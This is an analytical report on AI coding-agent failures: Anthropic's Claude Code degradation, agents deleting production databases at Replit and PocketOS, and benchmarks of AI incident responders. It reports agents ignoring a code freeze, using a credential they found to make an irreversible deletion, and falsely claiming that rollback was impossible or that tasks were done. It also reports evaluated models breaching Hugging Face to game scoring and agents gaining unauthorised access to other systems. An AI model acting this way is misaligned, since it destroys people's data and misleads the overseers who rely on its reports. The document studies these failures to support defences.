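The new promises concern the harness. More staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code. Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and engineers will test the effect of each line. Changes that might trade away intelligence will get a trial period and a gradual rollout. These measures match the faults closely, though a longer trial wouldn't have caught the reasoning bug unless the testers had left their sessions idle and been outside both experiments.

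### What users objected to

Many users were angrier about the company's answers than about the faults. When users claimed that Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude Code, Cherny replied "This is false" and pointed out that the lower effort setting had appeared in the changelog and in a dialog. That was accurate about the setting, but there was also a reasoning bug, which engineers fixed on 10 April. The next day another employee, Thariq Shihipar, said the company hadn't found evidence for the strongest claims. Anthropic published its full account on the 23rd. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) describes users who felt "gaslit" and some who cancelled their subscriptions. One engineer complained that people had made paying customers question the quality of their own work.

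LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need information during an incident rather than a detailed explanation weeks later. An early notice may be wrong or incomplete, as Anthropic's first one in August 2025 was, but it would still have let developers stop looking for the mistake in their own code.

Users also suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and was lowering the quality of Claude's answers to save it. The company admitted that demand had strained its infrastructure but denied lowering quality in response. The suspicion had some basis, because all three changes of 2026 were meant to reduce the number of tokens that Claude processed or wrote. But the changes also benefited users, who got faster answers and could do more within their usage limits, and the reasoning bug increased the computing load by causing cache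 misses. The public evidence doesn't establish the company's motives.

Anthropic's statements made it harder to trust. In September 2025 it wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. In April 2026 it said more broadly, "We never intentionally degrade our models", in a post explaining that it had knowingly traded a little intelligence for speed. Two months later it released Claude Fable 5, which secretly gave weaker answers to requests about building frontier AI systems. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed this in a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. After protests, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. Because the restriction was meant to limit misuse rather than save computing power, it contradicted the April statement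 but not the narrower one from September.

### Similar reports from other companies

Between Anthropic's two postmortems, OpenAI investigated complaints about its Codex tool. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported several small causes and no single large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI removed it. Repeatedly summarising long conversations to save space made answers less accurate. A bug in token selection made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a symptom much like that of Anthropic's corrupted probabilities. During the investigation, OpenAI moved all its staff to the setup that customers use, almost six months before Anthropic promised a similar but partial change for its own staff.

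High load can make a model's answers worse without anyone intending it. According to openclaweco's *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI found that users of its GLM-5 models were getting garbled and repetitive output on complex coding tasks, and attributed the problem to serving many requests at once. If that is right, users can be correct that a model gets worse at busy times even when its provider truthfully denies weakening it.

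In May 2026, OpenAI responded to a decline in GPT-5.5 within Codex much faster than Anthropic had, but explained far less. AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that the head of Codex acknowledged the complaints on 15 May and announced the next day that the team had fixed two issues. OpenAI published no postmortem, so outsiders don't know what the issues were.

Six weeks later a Codex user published an audit of 390,195 responses, described in *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* (2026). In 3,363 of them, the model's reasoning stopped at exactly 516 tokens. The audit gives a rate of 44.0% for GPT-5.5 and 1.3% for other models. Since 3,363 is less than 1% of all the responses, the 44.0% must be a share of a much smaller group. Still, it is hard to explain so many responses stopping at the same number by rising expectations. Another user ran the same hard problem ten times. The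 four runs that stopped at 516 tokens were all wrong, and the six that reasoned for 6,000 to 8,000 tokens were all right. If stopping early were unrelated to being wrong, a match this perfect would occur once in 210 times. By 9 July OpenAI had not explained the pattern, but users had found that adding "THIS IS HARD" to the prompt mitigated it.

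## Coding agents that deleted production data

A coding agent that can run commands on a live system can destroy a business's essential data in seconds. Two such deletions are unusually well described because in each case both the customer and the company whose platform held the data gave accounts.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit lets people build apps by describing what they want to an agent, a practice known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build a web app. A Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* describes the app as a front end for a database of business contacts.

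On 17 July, the eighth day, before the deletion, Lemkin complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, according to TechTarget. Lemkin also declared a freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. In its own account, SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. Standing instructions in a file also required the agent to show every proposed change before making it.

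According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, which cites Lemkin's screenshots, the agent then ran `npm run db:push`. A script with that name usually changes a database's tables to match the structure written in the code. Developers routinely run such scripts on test data, but the scripts can delete tables that hold records. The agent needed no special credentials because Replit used a single database for previews, testing and the live app at the time. The command deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

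Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data. SaaStr points out that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it had little basis for saying whether a rollback would work. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that the lesson was to challenge such statements.

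The damage was smaller than the headlines suggested. According to heise, Lemkin said the data were real but the app was a demo.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a hosting provider. Its founder, Jer Crane, used the code editor Cursor, whose agent was running Claude Opus 4.6. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, the agent deleted the live database in about nine seconds, according to Crane's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

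The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. It lacked credentials for the deletion, so it searched for some and found an API token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single `volumeDelete` request with the volume's ID, but the volume belonged to the live system.

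Railway's interface then showed no recent backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as saying "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the staff had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway still had the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), the company explains that it also keeps offsite "disaster backups", and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the interface. Neither Crane nor Railway makes clear which copy the engineers used. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane confirmed on Sunday that the data were back, and that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper,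 said the work took 30 minutes once the two made contact. Tom's Hardware describes the restoration as "apparently in full". PocketOS had waited about two days for it. Crane had publicly tagged Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell PocketOS whether recovery was possible.

Reports disagree about which key the agent used. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that it found a key to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and went looking for the backups after deleting the database. This is almost certainly wrong. Crane and Abdelwahab each put much of the blame on the other's side, but both describe a Railway token and print the same request to Railway's API. Smith's article draws on an interview with Archit Lohokare, who runs a company that sells credential software, and claims that this software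 would have flagged the AWS key or stopped the request before it reached AWS. The incident isn't evidence for that claim, since it involved neither an AWS key nor a request to AWS.

The two parties do disagree about the token itself. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment, and that this one had access to the whole account. He concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to pick. Both have a point. A token limited to staging couldn't have touched the live volume. But the narrower tokens on Abdelwahab's list differ in where they work and not in what they may do, so a token for managing the live system's domains could presumably still have deleted its data. (Railway also offers finer permissions,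 but for third-party apps that act on a user's behalf.)

### The model's error and its surroundings

In both cases the model made a mistake that a careful engineer would have avoided by stopping to ask. Replit's agent ran a command that changed data after its user had repeatedly forbidden changes. Cursor's agent took an irreversible step that nobody had asked for, without checking what the volume contained.

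The mistakes became expensive because of conditions that somebody had set up earlier.

| Condition | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of test and live systems | None: one database served both | Separate environments, but the token worked in both |
| Agent's access | Direct access to the live data | An account-wide token in a file it could read |
| Confirmation | The freeze existed only as an instruction | The API asked for none |
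| Undo | A working rollback, which the agent denied | 48 hours in the dashboard, none through the API |
| Backups | Available | Deleted or hidden along with the data, plus an offsite copy the customer didn't know about |

Changing almost any row would have prevented the loss or made it trivial, so "contributing factor" fits these incidents better than "root cause", as it did at Cloudflare.

PocketOS had two written safeguards, Cursor's system prompt and the project's own rules, which both discouraged destructive commands. Crane writes that both "failed simultaneously", but they weren't independent, because the same model had to read and follow both. If it failed to follow one, there was a good chance it would also fail to follow the other. Limiting what the token could do would have worked whether or not the model followed its instructions.

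Suppose an agent makes a destructive mistake once in 100,000 tasks, and a company's agents do 2,000 tasks a day. The company should expect such a mistake about every 50 days. If narrow permissions keep nine in ten of these mistakes away from live data, and tested backups undo nine in ten of the rest, the company permanently loses data about once in 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years. Halving the model's error rate instead would only increase the average time between mistakes from 50 days to 100. This calculation assumes that the protections fail independently, which isn't true if the backups are stored with the data.

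A dispute over an outage at Amazon involved the same distinction. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS had suffered a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said that the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its regions.

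The two accounts are easier to reconcile than their tone suggests. Amazon called the involvement of an AI tool a coincidence, which concedes that one was involved, and the newspaper's account is consistent with bad access settings having contributed. They differ over which factor to call the cause. Amazon's best argument is that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage. That is true, but the risk also depends on how often each would do it. If an agent is ten times more likely than an engineer to delete and rebuild a live environment, permissions that were tolerable for engineers become dangerous when agents inherit them. Amazon published no comparison of those rates. It did introduce mandatory peer review for access to production, which makes sense on either account.

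### What an agent's apology is worth

Both agents produced apologies. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" when it saw an apparently empty database. Cursor's agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presents the Cursor agent's statement as a confession, "the agent on the record, in writing".

An agent's explanation for deleting data, written afterward, is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model writes an explanation the way it writes anything else, by choosing likely tokens given the conversation so far. By then the conversation contains the rules, the command, the bad outcome and the user's angry question. A different model that hadn't deleted anything could read the same transcript and write much the same explanation. Nothing in the process requires the explanation to match the computation that led to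 the command.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) shows such a mismatch in a much simpler task. It traces the internal steps by which a small Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as school textbooks teach.

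The Replit agent's statements also contain checkable errors. It was wrong about the rollback, and it wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", though Lemkin had been building with it for nine days. Its story about panic is also incomplete. If the database already appeared empty before the command ran, either a query had failed or the records were already gone, and the public accounts don't establish which. NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a postmortem to determine what had happened. The database logs would be a much better source for that postmortem than the chat.

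Confessions can still give investigators leads. The Cursor agent quoted a rule against destructive commands, which is decent evidence that the rule was in its prompt, and Crane confirms that the wording is consistent with Cursor's published instructions. Its remark about staging suggests checking whether the request named an environment. (It didn't, only a volume ID.)

To learn why an agent acted, engineers can read what it wrote before running the command, when there was no deletion yet to justify. It is better to recreate the situation in a sandbox and run the agent many times, changing one thing at a time. If the agent deletes the volume in 12 of 100 runs, but never when the volume's name includes "production", the missing label mattered. If it deletes the volume equally often with and without a given rule, that rule had no effect. Neither Replit nor PocketOS has published such a test.

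### Counting agent failures

Similar incidents were reported in 2026 with newer models. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that speed, a person watching the screen could hardly have saved many. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that wiped a finished season. The problem is not confined to one company's models. The engineer Jack Vanlightly describes Google's Gemini CLI deleting a user's files within days of the Replit incident.

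Accounts like these can't show how often agents delete production data, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without harm over the same months, or how many deletions the victims never disclosed. (A later section covers laws that require companies to report incidents.) Agents are also much more widely used than before, so the number of accidents could rise even if each new model is safer than the last.

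*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines systems in which several agents divide a job, for instance as programmer and tester, and send each other messages. Its dataset contains more than 1,600 records of such systems at work, from seven software frameworks. Expert annotators studied 150 of these records closely and identified 14 kinds of failure, which they grouped into three categories.

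| Category | Kinds | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 5 | Disobeying the task's requirements, repeating steps, losing the conversation's history |
| Misalignment between agents | 6 | Failing to ask for clarification, withholding information, acting against one's own stated reasoning |
| Task verification | 3 | Stopping too early, checking incompletely, checking wrongly |

To see whether people could apply these labels consistently, Cemri and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

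κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. The annotators scored 0.88. If they would agree half the time by chance, that means they actually agreed in 94% of cases. The score is high partly because they had discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions as they went, so someone new to the list might do worse. A language model labelled the full dataset, and its agreement with the human experts was lower, at 0.77.

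Several of these labels fit the deletions. Replit's agent disobeyed its instructions. Cursor's agent didn't ask for clarification or verify what it was about to delete, though the taxonomy classes failing to ask as misalignment between agents, and Cursor's was a single agent. But the systems in the dataset were mostly solving programming and mathematics problems, where the worst outcome is a wrong answer, so the taxonomy covers how an agent went wrong but not how much damage it did. An agent that skips a check gets the same label whether it then submits a bad proof or erases a customer's bookings.

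*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real conditions. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and the ability to run commands. Some of the researchers deliberately tried to cause trouble. The paper describes eleven cases, including destructive actions and agents obeying people who had no authority over them. In one, an agent had no tool for deleting a particular email, so it reset its whole email setup and reported success, although the message remained with the email provider. In several other cases, the agent said it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. The researchers were looking for failures, so the cases show that such failures can happen but not how often. They also make the Replit agent's false report about backups look less like an isolated event.

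The largest known agent incident of 2026 happened during a test. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while the company was evaluating their cybersecurity skills. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), OpenAI said the models did this to get the answers to an internal test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, established from the agents' records that about 1,200 agents had been communicating with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Smith. METR also concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers. The records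 support the counts better than the motive, but messages that agents wrote to each other while they worked are still better evidence of their aims than an apology written afterwards.

Nine days later, according to TechTarget, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, and one of the incidents had gone unnoticed for months. On 5 August, Meta said that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had breached an outside company during a test. Unlike the deletions, these cases involved agents entering strangers' systems. An organisation will notice a deleted database quickly but may miss an intrusion that breaks nothing.

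### Narrow permissions

The most direct remedy is to give an agent only the access its task needs. Under Replit's current rules, for example, the agent can't modify the live database. It works on a development database and can see live data only through a read-only copy. When the user publishes the app, Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy of the live system, and applies them only after the user approves.

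This would have stopped the 2025 deletion, since the same command would have deleted test data instead. But not every app got this protection right away. On Replit's older infrastructure, a user who copied an app also copied the address of its database, so both apps and their published versions used the same one. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss, and warns that some published apps may have stopped working as a result. Mistakes can also still reach live data through publishing, the approved route. If a user renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when publishing, Replit drops the data in it.

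Narrow permissions take more time and are less convenient, because somebody has to work out in advance what a task requires, and an agent with too little access stops halfway. Lohokare told Smith that this is why people who build agents tend to grant broad access at the start. He has a product to sell, but the explanation is plausible, and Abdelwahab describes a similar problem at Railway, where the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Some jobs also need wide access, such as diagnosing outages, which requires an agent to read logs and settings from many systems.

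Railway offers a connection for agents in which the customer chooses the projects, the access expires quickly and the agent can use only a fixed set of tools. An agent with this connection could still use an old token it finds in a file, as the PocketOS agent did. Abdelwahab's claim that the connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong. The remedy also includes the tedious work of finding and cancelling old credentials everywhere an agent can read.

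### Confirmation steps

Crane's first demand was a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and he suggested typing the volume's name, a text message or an email. Typing the name wouldn't work, because an agent that can find a volume's ID can also type its name. A text message or email is much harder for the agent to answer, provided it has no access to the person's phone or inbox.

A confirmation request written by the agent can also repeat the agent's mistake. If the Cursor agent did mistake the volume for a staging one, it would have asked permission to delete a staging volume, and a busy developer might well have agreed. The platform has a record of which systems use the volume, so a useful request has to come from the platform and list those systems.

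People also stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless. If an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the user will approve harmless requests for about 100 days before a dangerous one appears. Nurses at Michigan Medicine grew tired of a sepsis alarm that was right one time in eight, and dangerous requests in this example are over a thousand times rarer than correct alarms were there. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests, and the company began letting a second model judge some of them instead. This leaves users with fewer requests to review, but the second model can also make mistakes.

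Asking for approval only before destructive actions would help if software could reliably recognise them. `volumeDelete` is easy to recognise, but `npm run db:push` has nothing in its name that signals danger, and the same command can be routine on one database and destructive on another. This is a good reason to separate the databases first, after which most commands don't need anyone's approval.

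### Reversible actions

Railway's main fix was to make deletion reversible. Its dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, and after the PocketOS incident Railway made the API do the same. Reversible deletion is probably the best trade-off of the three remedies, because it barely slows an agent down, doesn't depend on anyone's judgement beforehand, and also works when a person makes the mistake.

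The recovery window has to be longer than the time it takes to notice a deletion. PocketOS noticed at once, but if an agent deletes a little-used volume at six on a Friday evening, nobody may notice until nine on Monday morning, 63 hours later. Replit allows seven days to restore a removed production database. Longer windows increase storage costs and delay erasure when customers want data gone, for instance after a person asks a company to erase their records. Scripts that delete volumes to free space immediately may also need changes.

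Undo features don't always cover what users expect. According to Replit, rolling a project back to an earlier checkpoint leaves the database unchanged by default and never automatically restores the live database. Users have to restore that separately, and Replit's listed plans include scheduled backups only for paying customers. After a restore, staff also have to merge in by hand anything customers entered since the backup. PocketOS had this problem because its three-month-old copy lacked new customers whom its payment system was still billing.

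Some actions an agent takes can't be undone. Lohokare gave Smith an example in which somebody asked an agent to create a sample database for testing. The agent found a login key, copied real customer records from a live server, and put them where the whole team could see them. Deleting the copy afterwards doesn't help if people have already read the records. Emails and payments can't be undone either, so limiting the agent's permissions matters more for these actions.

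Teams need to test backups as well as keep them. Crane did not learn that deleting a volume also deleted its visible backups until the volume was gone, and learned of the offsite copies two days after that. Railway's documentation had warned that the backups would be deleted. Deleting a spare volume and trying to recover its data would have revealed the problem in an afternoon.

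## AI systems as on-call engineers

Several companies now sell AI agents that diagnose outages, and Anthropic uses Claude to help investigate its own outages. Alex Palcuie, one of the engineers who keep Claude running, described the results in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the QCon London conference in March 2026. Since January, he had been consulting Claude before checking his monitoring dashboards. But he says Claude does not fix Anthropic's incidents, and he points out that his team is still hiring.

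Palcuie considers Claude superhuman at gathering signals, because it can run dozens of queries in parallel and doesn't get bored after 2,000 lines of logs, but he doesn't trust it to work out what those signals mean.

### A burst of errors on New Year's Eve

On 31 December 2025 a growing number of requests to Claude Opus 4.5 returned HTTP 500 errors, and Palcuie asked Claude to investigate. Claude queried the last hour of errors and within seconds traced them to the image-processing code. That code had been live for weeks without trouble, so Claude read some of the failing requests. One contained a PDF and exactly 22 images, the number that triggered the bug.

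Claude then found that about 200 accounts were sending these requests, and that all of them had started that night. They belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 accounts created at about nine a minute, with email addresses that followed the same template. The other 3,800 had sent nothing yet. Claude concluded that this was fraud and that the errors were a side issue.

Palcuie says he would have looked only at the errors and reported a bug to the team that runs the API, without calling in the account abuse team on New Year's Eve. Claude found the fraud without being asked about accounts, which is impressive, but it had help from two files. Palcuie had written one for it that describes the path of a request through Anthropic's servers, and the other, a company-wide file, explains the main tables in the data warehouse. With these, Claude could answer each question with a database query.

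### Why a lost cache looks like rising demand

Claude did much worse on a kind of incident that Anthropic has often. To produce a token, a language model has to take account of all the text before it. In a step called attention, it computes two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value, and these don't change as the text grows. Servers therefore save them in a key-value cache. Without one, producing 1,000 tokens after a 1,000-token prompt would mean processing the prompt again for every new token, along with everything written since:

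1,000 + 1,001 + … + 1,999 ≈ 1.5 million token computations

With the cache, the server processes each token once, about 2,000 in all. In the first stage, called prefill, it reads the whole prompt in one pass and fills the cache. It then adds one token at a time.

The cache can take up gigabytes and is easy to lose. When it is lost, the servers have to repeat the prefill for prompts they have already processed. Suppose 10,000 requests arrive each minute, each with 500 new tokens on top of a 20,000-token conversation. If the cache holds every conversation, the servers prefill 5 million tokens a minute. If it loses one conversation in twenty, that triples to 15 million, even though users are sending the same requests as before. Servers that fall behind return errors, and programs that automatically retry can then increase the actual number of requests.

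On Palcuie's graphs, requests roughly double when errors appear, and later both fall together. Each time, Claude said that demand had risen and Anthropic needed more servers. Adding servers might relieve the symptoms, but the cache would still be broken. Checking how often requests find their conversation in the cache would distinguish a broken cache from higher demand, but an engineer has to know to check.

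Palcuie corrected Claude on this point six or seven times. He could add a note to Claude's standing instructions so that it handles this case, but he expects it to keep confusing correlation with causation in the "other 99 situations" that nobody has written a note about. People make the same mistake, and he says Claude's explanation would immediately sway a new colleague. Experienced engineers do better because they have seen this outage many times.

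### Why Palcuie distrusts the draft postmortems

Anthropic's engineers also use Claude to write postmortems. Palcuie gives it the incident's chat channel, a transcript of the video call and a template. This saves hours of collating timelines, and he describes the result as a readable story that is about 80% finished.

According to Palcuie, when Claude explains an incident, it too quickly attributes it to a single root cause, usually the last change before the trouble, even though an incident has many contributing factors, including the company's own processes. Claude also lacks the history of a system that may be ten years old, such as why nobody ever tested the backup database. That history isn't in the chat channel unless someone mentioned it during the incident.

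A fluent draft with a wrong explanation can do more damage than an obviously incomplete one. Palcuie has seen unreviewed documents spread through a company and asks engineers not to share a draft until someone has checked it. The drafts are also reused later, when Claude summarises old postmortems to help plan future work.

His team now instructs Claude to insert a "todo for a human" wherever it is uncertain, and people must resolve every todo before a postmortem becomes official. The rule is sensible and takes little effort, but it misses errors that Claude doesn't doubt. Claude blamed a shortage of servers "every single time" the cache was lost, so a draft about one of those incidents might have had no todo beside the wrong diagnosis.

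### A 617-line guide from one debugging session

Anthropic's *Claude on call*, a later account by the engineer Sachin Malhotra, is more optimistic. For several months, Claude has been the first responder to failures in continuous integration, the system that builds and tests each change to the company's code. Claude's first analysis comes a median of 14 minutes after an incident starts, and in the fastest cases Claude has identified the cause within four.

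In one example, a colleague told Malhotra at ten in the evening that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. Claude found that they had disappeared that morning, when someone turned on a feature flag (a switch that enables new code). It advised that turning the flag off would be safe. The colleague did so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal.

Claude works from written instructions, and the longest that Malhotra describes is a 617-line guide to investigating one class of bug. He worked through a real incident with Claude turn by turn, then had Claude convert the conversation into a file. The guide contains every step he takes in a typical investigation. This method can capture habits that an engineer might forget to mention in an interview, because the engineer has to spell out each one to get the work done, but it misses any steps that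 the incident didn't require.

The team also keeps a file named `lessons.md`. After each incident, Claude adds what happened, the cause, the fix and anything surprising, and it reads the file before every new investigation. If a pattern recurs often enough, the team moves it into a guide. Malhotra's favourite entry is about the time he drew a conclusion from a configuration file before checking the measurements. The entry now includes the advice, "query the data first, then theorize."

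Claude adds entries automatically, which is in tension with Palcuie's warning about unreviewed postmortems. The team stores its instructions and lessons in a shared code repository, where colleagues can correct them, but Malhotra doesn't say that anyone checks each entry. If Claude had recorded "capacity shortage" when the real cause was a lost cache, the next investigation would have started with the wrong explanation.

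People still do much of the work, suggesting hypotheses and redirecting the investigation when Claude's first hypothesis is wrong. Claude usually proposes a fix as a code change, which the on-call engineer reviews, merges and deploys. But a separate agent, with Malhotra's own permissions, gradually releases new features and can expand or reduce their rollout by itself.

The account promotes Claude Tag and ends with an invitation to set it up. It doesn't give the number of incidents, how often the first analysis was right, or how long the work took engineers before they had Claude Tag. Its claim that Claude wrote the first situation report in every recent incident "that had one" excludes incidents without a report. Malhotra's system is also narrower than the one Palcuie looks after. When Malhotra's system fails, Anthropic's engineers have to wait, but customers keep getting answers, and the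 engineers can usually rerun a failed test to check a theory. Malhotra's success therefore doesn't contradict Palcuie's doubts.

### Finding a fault that somebody planted

Controlled tests can supply the success rates that both accounts lack. An early one, OpenRCA (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), contains 335 failures from three companies' systems and 68 gigabytes of logs and measurements. For each failure, a model had to identify one or more of the faulty component, the time and the reason, and an answer counted only if every requested part was right. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 11.34% of the failures (38 cases) when it used a program that let it analyse the data by writing code, and 5.37% when it was instead given the measurements that engineers had found most useful.

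OpenRCA uses recorded data, so a model can't try anything out. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) lets agents work on live systems. It deploys an application, such as a hotel booking site, on a cluster of machines, sends it traffic and injects a fault. The agent investigates, submits a diagnosis and then tries to repair the system. A language model grades the diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions, and it agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sample diagnoses. A program checks whether the system has recovered. Each agent attempted each of the 90 problems three times.

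The researchers repeated the test with noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a program elsewhere that crashes and restarts.

| Agent and model | Diagnosis, no noise | Diagnosis, noise | Mitigation, no noise | Mitigation, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 61.1% |
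| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% | 40.4% | 41.9% |

Noise lowered the diagnosis rate for every agent, by about ten percentage points for the three stronger ones. The agents took the first plausible anomaly to be the fault. In several cases they found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it didn't fit the anomaly they were pursuing. Claude seems to have made the same error with the lost cache, since a jump in requests is the first thing anyone sees on the graph.

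Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) studied such errors directly in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*. They ran six open models on 48,000 simulated failures and used another model to check a sample of about 3,000 runs for 16 kinds of faulty reasoning they had defined. When a model fixed on one hypothesis too early, stalled, chose its evidence arbitrarily or ignored evidence against its theory, it was at least 45% less likely to be right. Withholding the alerts based on traces, which record a request's path through the services, often improved the answers. The models were small or older and did poorly overall. Even with three guesses, the best found the right component and type of fault in only 36% of cases on the easier system and 9% on the harder one.

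SREGym's hardest problems involve faults below or between the applications. In one, a disk occasionally fails to read data. In every run, Claude Code and Stratus blamed the application's error handling and never proposed checking the disk. In others, a short overload makes requests time out, automatic retries add more load, and the system stays overloaded after the original trigger is gone. No agent identified both conditions that kept the system overloaded.

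Without noise, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the problems that Clark and colleagues had taken from older tests, compared with 28.2% of those with new kinds of failure. The exact figure for the new problems is unreliable because there are only 13 of them. With noise, Claude Code's successful runs on them rose from 11 of 39 to 19 (48.7%), though the distractions probably didn't help.

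### Repairs that don't hold

In SREGym, agents repaired the system in 22% to 62% of the runs in which their diagnosis was wrong. Some recognised a symptom and applied a remedy that happened to work, while others kept trying remedies until one did. Such a repair is often good enough during an outage, but it seems to confirm the wrong diagnosis, which is a bad starting point for a postmortem or an entry in a lessons file.

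*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tests repairs more strictly and uses newer models. Its 20 tasks involve systems such as an online shop and a workplace chat service, and an agent has an hour for each. After the agent declares the repair finished, the test keeps sending traffic for three minutes, restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent hasn't damaged data or changed anything outside its permitted scope. Across 3,000 attempts by ten models, the best configuration passed 64.3% of the time.

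The agents took their first correct action early, after a median of 3.3 minutes. They carried out every step of the reference repair in 1,638 attempts, but 672 of those attempts still failed. About half of these failures occurred only because the service was still performing badly when the test measured it, for instance with a backlog of work or duplicate records remaining. Nearly all the other failed attempts broke a safety check, and in some of them the agent undid a correct repair by changing the same setting again.

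In 595 attempts at tasks with several faults, agents repaired only some of the faults. They declared the job complete in 549 of those attempts, but only 15 of the 595 passed. This resembles Palcuie's complaint that Claude settles on one explanation for an incident that has several.

Letting the models reason for longer barely helped. Across the eight models with five effort settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, a difference that could easily be chance, while the cost per attempt more than doubled. The test is limited because 13 of its 20 tasks use the same chat system and because it counts repeated refusals on cybersecurity grounds as failures.

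Most of these tests also lack a human score for comparison. Fu and colleagues cite one from another benchmark, on database faults, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. That comparison covers only one kind of software and a specialised job.

### Sixty faults in an hour

In each of these tests, the agent gets one incident at a time and is told that something is wrong. On-call engineers get a stream of alerts, some of them false, and have to decide which ones belong together. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this by injecting about 60 faults into a running system over an hour, with around six active at any moment, and starting the agent every two minutes to deal with whatever it finds. Some faults come from code changes that passed the usual tests, so the right response may be a rollback.

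For each fault, let *a* be 1 if the agent connected the right alerts to an incident, *b* be 1 if it found the source, and *c* be 1 if it repaired the fault, with 0 otherwise. The score is

100 × average of (*a* + *ab* + *abc*) / 3

so an agent that located every fault and repaired none would get 67. The best of ten methods got 41.3. It used fixed rules to group the alerts and called a language model once per round. In second place, with 33.5, was a runbook, a set of fixed rules with no language model at all. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults.

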